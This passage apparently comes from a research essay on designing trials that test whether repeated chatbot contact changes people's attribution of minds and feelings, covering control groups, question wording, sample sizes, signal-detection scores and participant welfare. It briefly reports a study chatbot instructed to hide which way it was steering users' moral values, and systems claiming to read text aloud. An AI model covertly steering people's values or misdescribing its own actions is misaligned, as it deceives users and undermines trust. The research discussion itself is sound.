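With contact and warmth, this makes five features with two settings each, or 32 combinations. Each person counts in all five comparisons, so the trial would not need 32 times as many people. But finding out whether contact matters more when the chatbot has a memory, for example, would take about four times as many people as finding an equally large overall effect of contact.

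Some further groups would rule out other explanations.

| Group | What people in it do | What researchers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript readers | Read the conversations of one high-contact participant, on the same days | Whether talking to the chatbot adds anything to seeing its replies |
| Puzzle players | Do word puzzles every day, then read one short sample conversation and rate the chatbot | Whether any regular contact makes a difference |
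| People questioned once | Have forty conversations but answer no questions about minds until the last day | Whether answering the same questions repeatedly changes the answers |

Pairing each reader with a talker matters because, in the experiments by Jacobs and colleagues, the readers saw more varied replies than many of the talkers got. These talkers would have to agree to let a stranger read their conversations, which could make them more guarded, so all the other talkers should get the same warning.

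The first ratings should come right after the first conversation, or researchers could miss an early peak. The last should come some months after contact stops. If the difference between the groups disappeared within weeks, it would look more like a passing impression than a new belief. Guingrich and Graziano contacted people again after four weeks, but asked about their social lives and whether they still used Replika, not whether they saw a mind in it. A closer precedent is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), which measured people's moral judgments again two weeks after they had talked to a chatbot. Researchers would also have to ask participants about their use of other chatbots, since a third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' main trial had already used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year.

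### The study proposed in 2026

Andreea Zaman and Scott Hale have proposed a study of repeated contact to find the "tipping point" at which people stop treating an AI as a tool and begin to see a mind in it. Their proposal appears in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings of a workshop on AI and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and want).

Participants will have five sessions in a simulated online town that resembles the game The Sims. In each session they will debate a civic issue, such as climate change, with a partner and try to agree on a recommendation. The partner will be either an AI or a trained person following a fixed script, and participants will not learn which until the end. The AI will either remember earlier sessions or not, and will tend either to agree or to disagree with the participant.

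After each session, participants will rate their partner's theory of mind, other mental states and consciousness. They will also guess what the partner believes about particular issues and say how confident they are. The researchers will check these guesses against the partner's stated positions.

The study could show whether memory and agreeableness lead people to see more mind in an AI, and whether their effects grow over five sessions. Ratings of the human partners would also help researchers interpret the AI's ratings. If people rated the AI's feelings at 40 out of 100, for example, they would be treating it as much closer to a human if they rated a scripted person at 45 than if they rated that person at 90.

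But Zaman and Hale plan to give everyone five sessions, so they could not compare people with different amounts of contact. If ratings rose between the first session and the fifth, the cause could be familiarity, the change of topic, or answering the same questions again.

Hiding the partner's identity creates another difficulty. A woman who thinks she is debating with a person will assume that her partner has feelings. If the partner repeats an odd phrase in the third session and she realizes it is a machine, her rating might drop from 80 to 5. Zaman and Hale define a tipping point as a session at which ratings change abruptly, so this would count as one, although it would show only when she discovered what her partner was. Unlike her, most chatbot users know from the start that they are talking to a machine. The researchers could ask participants after each session how likely they think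 the partner is to be human, and add a group that knows it is talking to an AI.

Abrupt changes also occur by chance. Five sessions allow four changes from one session to the next, so three kinds of rating give twelve changes to test. If the researchers tested each at the 5 per cent level and the tests were independent, they would have a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one tipping point where none existed. Looking only at group averages could hide real tipping points, because the average would rise smoothly if people changed their minds suddenly but in different sessions.

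### What people mean by their answers

The wording of the questions can matter as much as the study's design. Ladak and colleagues asked, "To what extent can this entity experience physical or emotional pain?", and asked the same about pleasure. Researchers can ask these same questions about a chatbot, a dog or a rock. Answers to a yes-or-no question about whether something has a mind are harder to interpret.

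In the six robot studies that Koban and Banks pooled, people who saw more emotion in the robot, Ray, were only moderately more likely to say it had a mind. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of saying so would have about a 64 per cent chance if she rated Ray's emotions one point higher.

Emotion ratings do not explain the differences between the studies very well, either. In one study, which used standard tests of how people reason about other minds, the average emotion rating was 2.68 and 70 per cent said that Ray had a mind. In another, where people watched videos of Ray behaving morally or immorally, the average was slightly higher, at 3.01, but only 38 per cent said yes. The participants also differed, so we can't tell how much the videos contributed to the gap. But researchers who relied on the yes-or-no question in a trial could easily miss a change in how much feeling people attribute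 to a machine, or mistake some other change for one.

The link could also run in either direction. People may notice signs of emotion and then conclude that the robot has a mind, or decide that it has a mind and then rate its emotions to match. Koban and Banks also point out that people may be reluctant to admit seeing a mind in a simple machine. Asking the questions in random order would help with the problem of direction but not with this reluctance.

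How often people thank a machine is even weaker evidence of whether they see a mind in it, because it mostly reflects their manners. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* reports that people saw thanking an AI assistant as beneficial and almost free of moral concern. They also widely accepted deleting a personal AI that expresses feelings and asks not to be "killed". A person who regularly thanks a chatbot may therefore see nothing wrong with deleting it.

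People also speak figuratively. If a man says his chatbot gets tired in the afternoon, researchers could ask whether he means this the way he might say his car hates the cold, or the way he would say his dog is tired. They should also ask participants separately whether the chatbot *seems* to feel and whether it *does*, as Kirk and colleagues did.

A behavioural test provides stronger evidence if participants must give something up to be kind. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played three rounds of a game with the language model GPT-4o. In each round they could harm it for a small bonus, in which case it vividly simulated suffering, or give up the bonus and receive its thanks. Participants were generally sceptical that AI can suffer, but on average they harmed it in only 1.4 of the three rounds. They became less willing to harm it in later rounds.

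The change over the rounds could have come from the chatbot's responses rather than from familiarity. By then people had read a description of agony or a warm thank-you, and either could have put them off. People might also give up the money because they dislike reading about suffering, just as they might walk out of a violent film without worrying about the actors. Researchers could check this by telling some participants that they will never see the chatbot's response. They could also vary the bonus to see how much money people will give up to spare the chatbot. If the high-contact group gave up more than the low-contact group, familiarity would have changed how they act, whatever they believed.

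People in Kirk and colleagues' trial also had to give up time to say goodbye to the chatbot. Those who did were much sadder that the conversations were over (65.6 out of 100, against 35.9 for those who didn't), so they probably weren't just being polite. But this doesn't show that they thought the chatbot could feel.

### How many people a trial needs

A small trial can miss a real effect. The usual formula for comparing two averages gives the number of people needed in each group:

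n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

In this formula, d is the difference the researchers want to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 from 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the formula gives about 392 people per group. If 15 per cent dropped out, as in Guingrich and Graziano's study, researchers would have to recruit about 461 per group.

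Guingrich and Graziano finished with groups of 78 and 77. By the same reasoning, groups of that size have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be about 11 points. The chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or 5 points, would be only about one in four. Even if the two groups' average ratings were identical, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.31 to 0.31 standard deviations, so it could not rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

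The effect of familiarity could well be smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. In the experiments Lowe reviewed, contact between human groups reduced prejudice by only 0.08 standard deviations on average. Detecting a difference that small would take about 2,450 people per group. Researchers could halve that number, approximately, by also asking for ratings at the start and adjusting for them, if the first and last ratings correlated at 0.7. But everyone would then have answered the questions before, so it would be more important to include a group questioned only at the end.

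Asking a yes-or-no question about whether a machine has a mind requires a larger sample than using a rating scale. If more contact raised emotion ratings by 0.2 standard deviations, and that increase affected people's yes-or-no answers as strongly as the robot studies suggest, the share saying yes would rise from 50 to about 54.5 per cent. Detecting that would take roughly 1,900 people per group, nearly five times as many as the rating scale requires.

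### Accuracy and generosity

Even a large trial with good measures would show only whether people came to see more or less mind in a chatbot. To find out whether contact makes people better judges, researchers need cases where they know the answer. They could ask people whether hens, mice, thermostats and wind-up toys feel anything, since scientists, at least, broadly agree about these cases.

Let H be the share of "it feels" answers for the beings agreed to feel, and F the share for the things agreed not to. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, turns these into two scores:

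d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 80 per cent becomes about 0.84. A higher d' means people are better at telling the two kinds apart. A lower c means they say "it feels" more readily, whatever they are judging.

Suppose that, before any contact with the chatbot, people say "it feels" for 60 per cent of the animals and 20 per cent of the objects. The table shows two ways their answers might change.

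| | H | F | d' | c | Correct answers, with equal numbers of animals and objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 70% |
| After, more generous | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.09 | −0.29 | 70% |
| After, more discerning | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |

In the second row, people recognize more of the animals as able to feel, but they also say that twice as many thermostats and toys can feel. They attribute feeling more readily but are no better at judging which things can feel. Researchers who asked only about animals would mistake this for progress. In the third row, people recognize more of the animals without making more mistakes about the objects.

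Researchers who use these scores assume that people's impressions of both kinds follow bell curves with about the same spread. Someone who says yes to all five animals on a short list has an H of 1, for which z is infinite, so researchers have to use longer lists, combine people's answers or apply a correction.

A current chatbot can't go in either list, because the result would depend on what the researchers had assumed about it. Everyone who came to believe that the chatbot feels would count as less accurate if researchers had put it with the thermostats, and as more accurate if they had put it with the hens.

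There is also no agreed way to find out where it belongs. Comșa notes that most experts doubt current AI is conscious, but that no theory of consciousness is generally accepted and that different theories can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. Asking the chatbot would not help, since its training shapes what it says about itself. Some systems have claimed to read a text aloud to check how it flows, which they cannot do.

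In a trial, the scores for hens and thermostats would still show whether weeks with a chatbot made people more inclined to see feeling in everything. But someone who rates hens and thermostats accurately could still be wrong about chatbots. Researchers can directly check other beliefs about a chatbot, such as whether it will remember a conversation tomorrow or what position it will take in a debate. Spending time with a chatbot may well make people more accurate about these things but no more accurate about whether it feels.

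### Results that would count against each theory

If people who had more contact with a chatbot came to see more felt experience in it, that alone would not show which theory was right, because the need for company, a growing relationship and new evidence could each produce the rise. Researchers would need further tests to separate these explanations. They could ask people which of two replies the chatbot really gave, to measure how well they predict it, and switch some of the high-contact group to a much better model near the end.

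Researchers could also use the debriefing, when they explain the study to participants. They would reveal that they had chosen at random whether each participant's chatbot would say it had feelings, and then ask participants to rate the chatbot again.

| Theory | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Three-factor theory, through knowledge and prediction | People get much better at predicting the chatbot but see just as many human qualities in it |
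| Three-factor theory, through the need for company | People who want company see no more mind in a warm chatbot than others do, even after forty conversations |
| Three-phase model of Lemaignan and colleagues | Anthropomorphism climbs steadily for eight weeks, with no early peak |
| Surprise, as De Santis and Rizzi describe it | The chatbot stops surprising people but seems just as minded, and a much better model makes no difference |
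| Signals, as Macrine describes them | Momentary reactions fade although the chatbot's manner stays the same |
| Intentional stance | People stop using beliefs and goals to predict the chatbot, although they have found no better way |
| Phenomenal stance | Practice at predicting a chatbot that shows no sign of feeling makes people more concerned for it |
| Relational view | People form a relationship with the chatbot but think they owe it no more than transcript readers do |
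| Evidential view | People accept that chance decided what the chatbot said about its feelings, yet remain just as sure that it feels because of what it said |

One weakness of the debriefing test is that someone may have several reasons for thinking that a chatbot feels, so her rating might hardly change when she loses one. Researchers would have to ask for her reasons before the debriefing as well as after it. The test of the need for company is weaker still, because researchers can't randomly assign that need for eight weeks without deliberately making people lonely.

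### Limits on making people attached

A trial of familiarity may create the attachment it studies. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23 per cent of people grew sadder about the end of each week's conversations while liking the chatbot less, a pattern the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. Discussing emotional topics with a warm version was associated with about one extra case for every 11 people, compared with discussing policy with a cold one. At the same rate, a group of 392 would include about 36 extra cases. The researchers sorted people by the direction of these changes, whatever their size, so the pattern is a warning sign rather than a diagnosis. But eight weeks of contact could have a larger effect than four.

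Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to stop a conversation and report harm, sent them educational material every week, and explained the study at the end. Participants used the button only for technical problems. A longer trial should have at least these protections, plus rules agreed in advance for stopping if participants become distressed. Researchers interested in belief could also reduce the risk by avoiding the moderately warm chatbot, which produced the most attachment but not the strongest belief in AI consciousness.

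Excluding people who are very lonely or mentally unwell would be safer, but the results might then not apply to the people most likely to become attached. Researchers could instead follow very lonely or unwell people who have already chosen to use a companion chatbot, without asking them to use it more. This would give weaker evidence about cause, but no one would become dependent on a chatbot because a study had assigned it to them.

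The chatbot's claims about its feelings could mislead participants. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the chatbot had instructions not to reveal which way it was guiding people. In a trial of familiarity, researchers could instead tell everyone at the start that the research team may have decided what the chatbot says about itself. This might weaken the effect of its claims, but participants would know what they were agreeing to.

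Debriefing may not undo the trial's effects on participants. A man who has spent eight weeks with a chatbot that said it was afraid of being switched off could accept the explanation and still lie awake worrying about the chatbot. Researchers should ask participants about such worries again a month later, and someone from the team should be available to talk to them.
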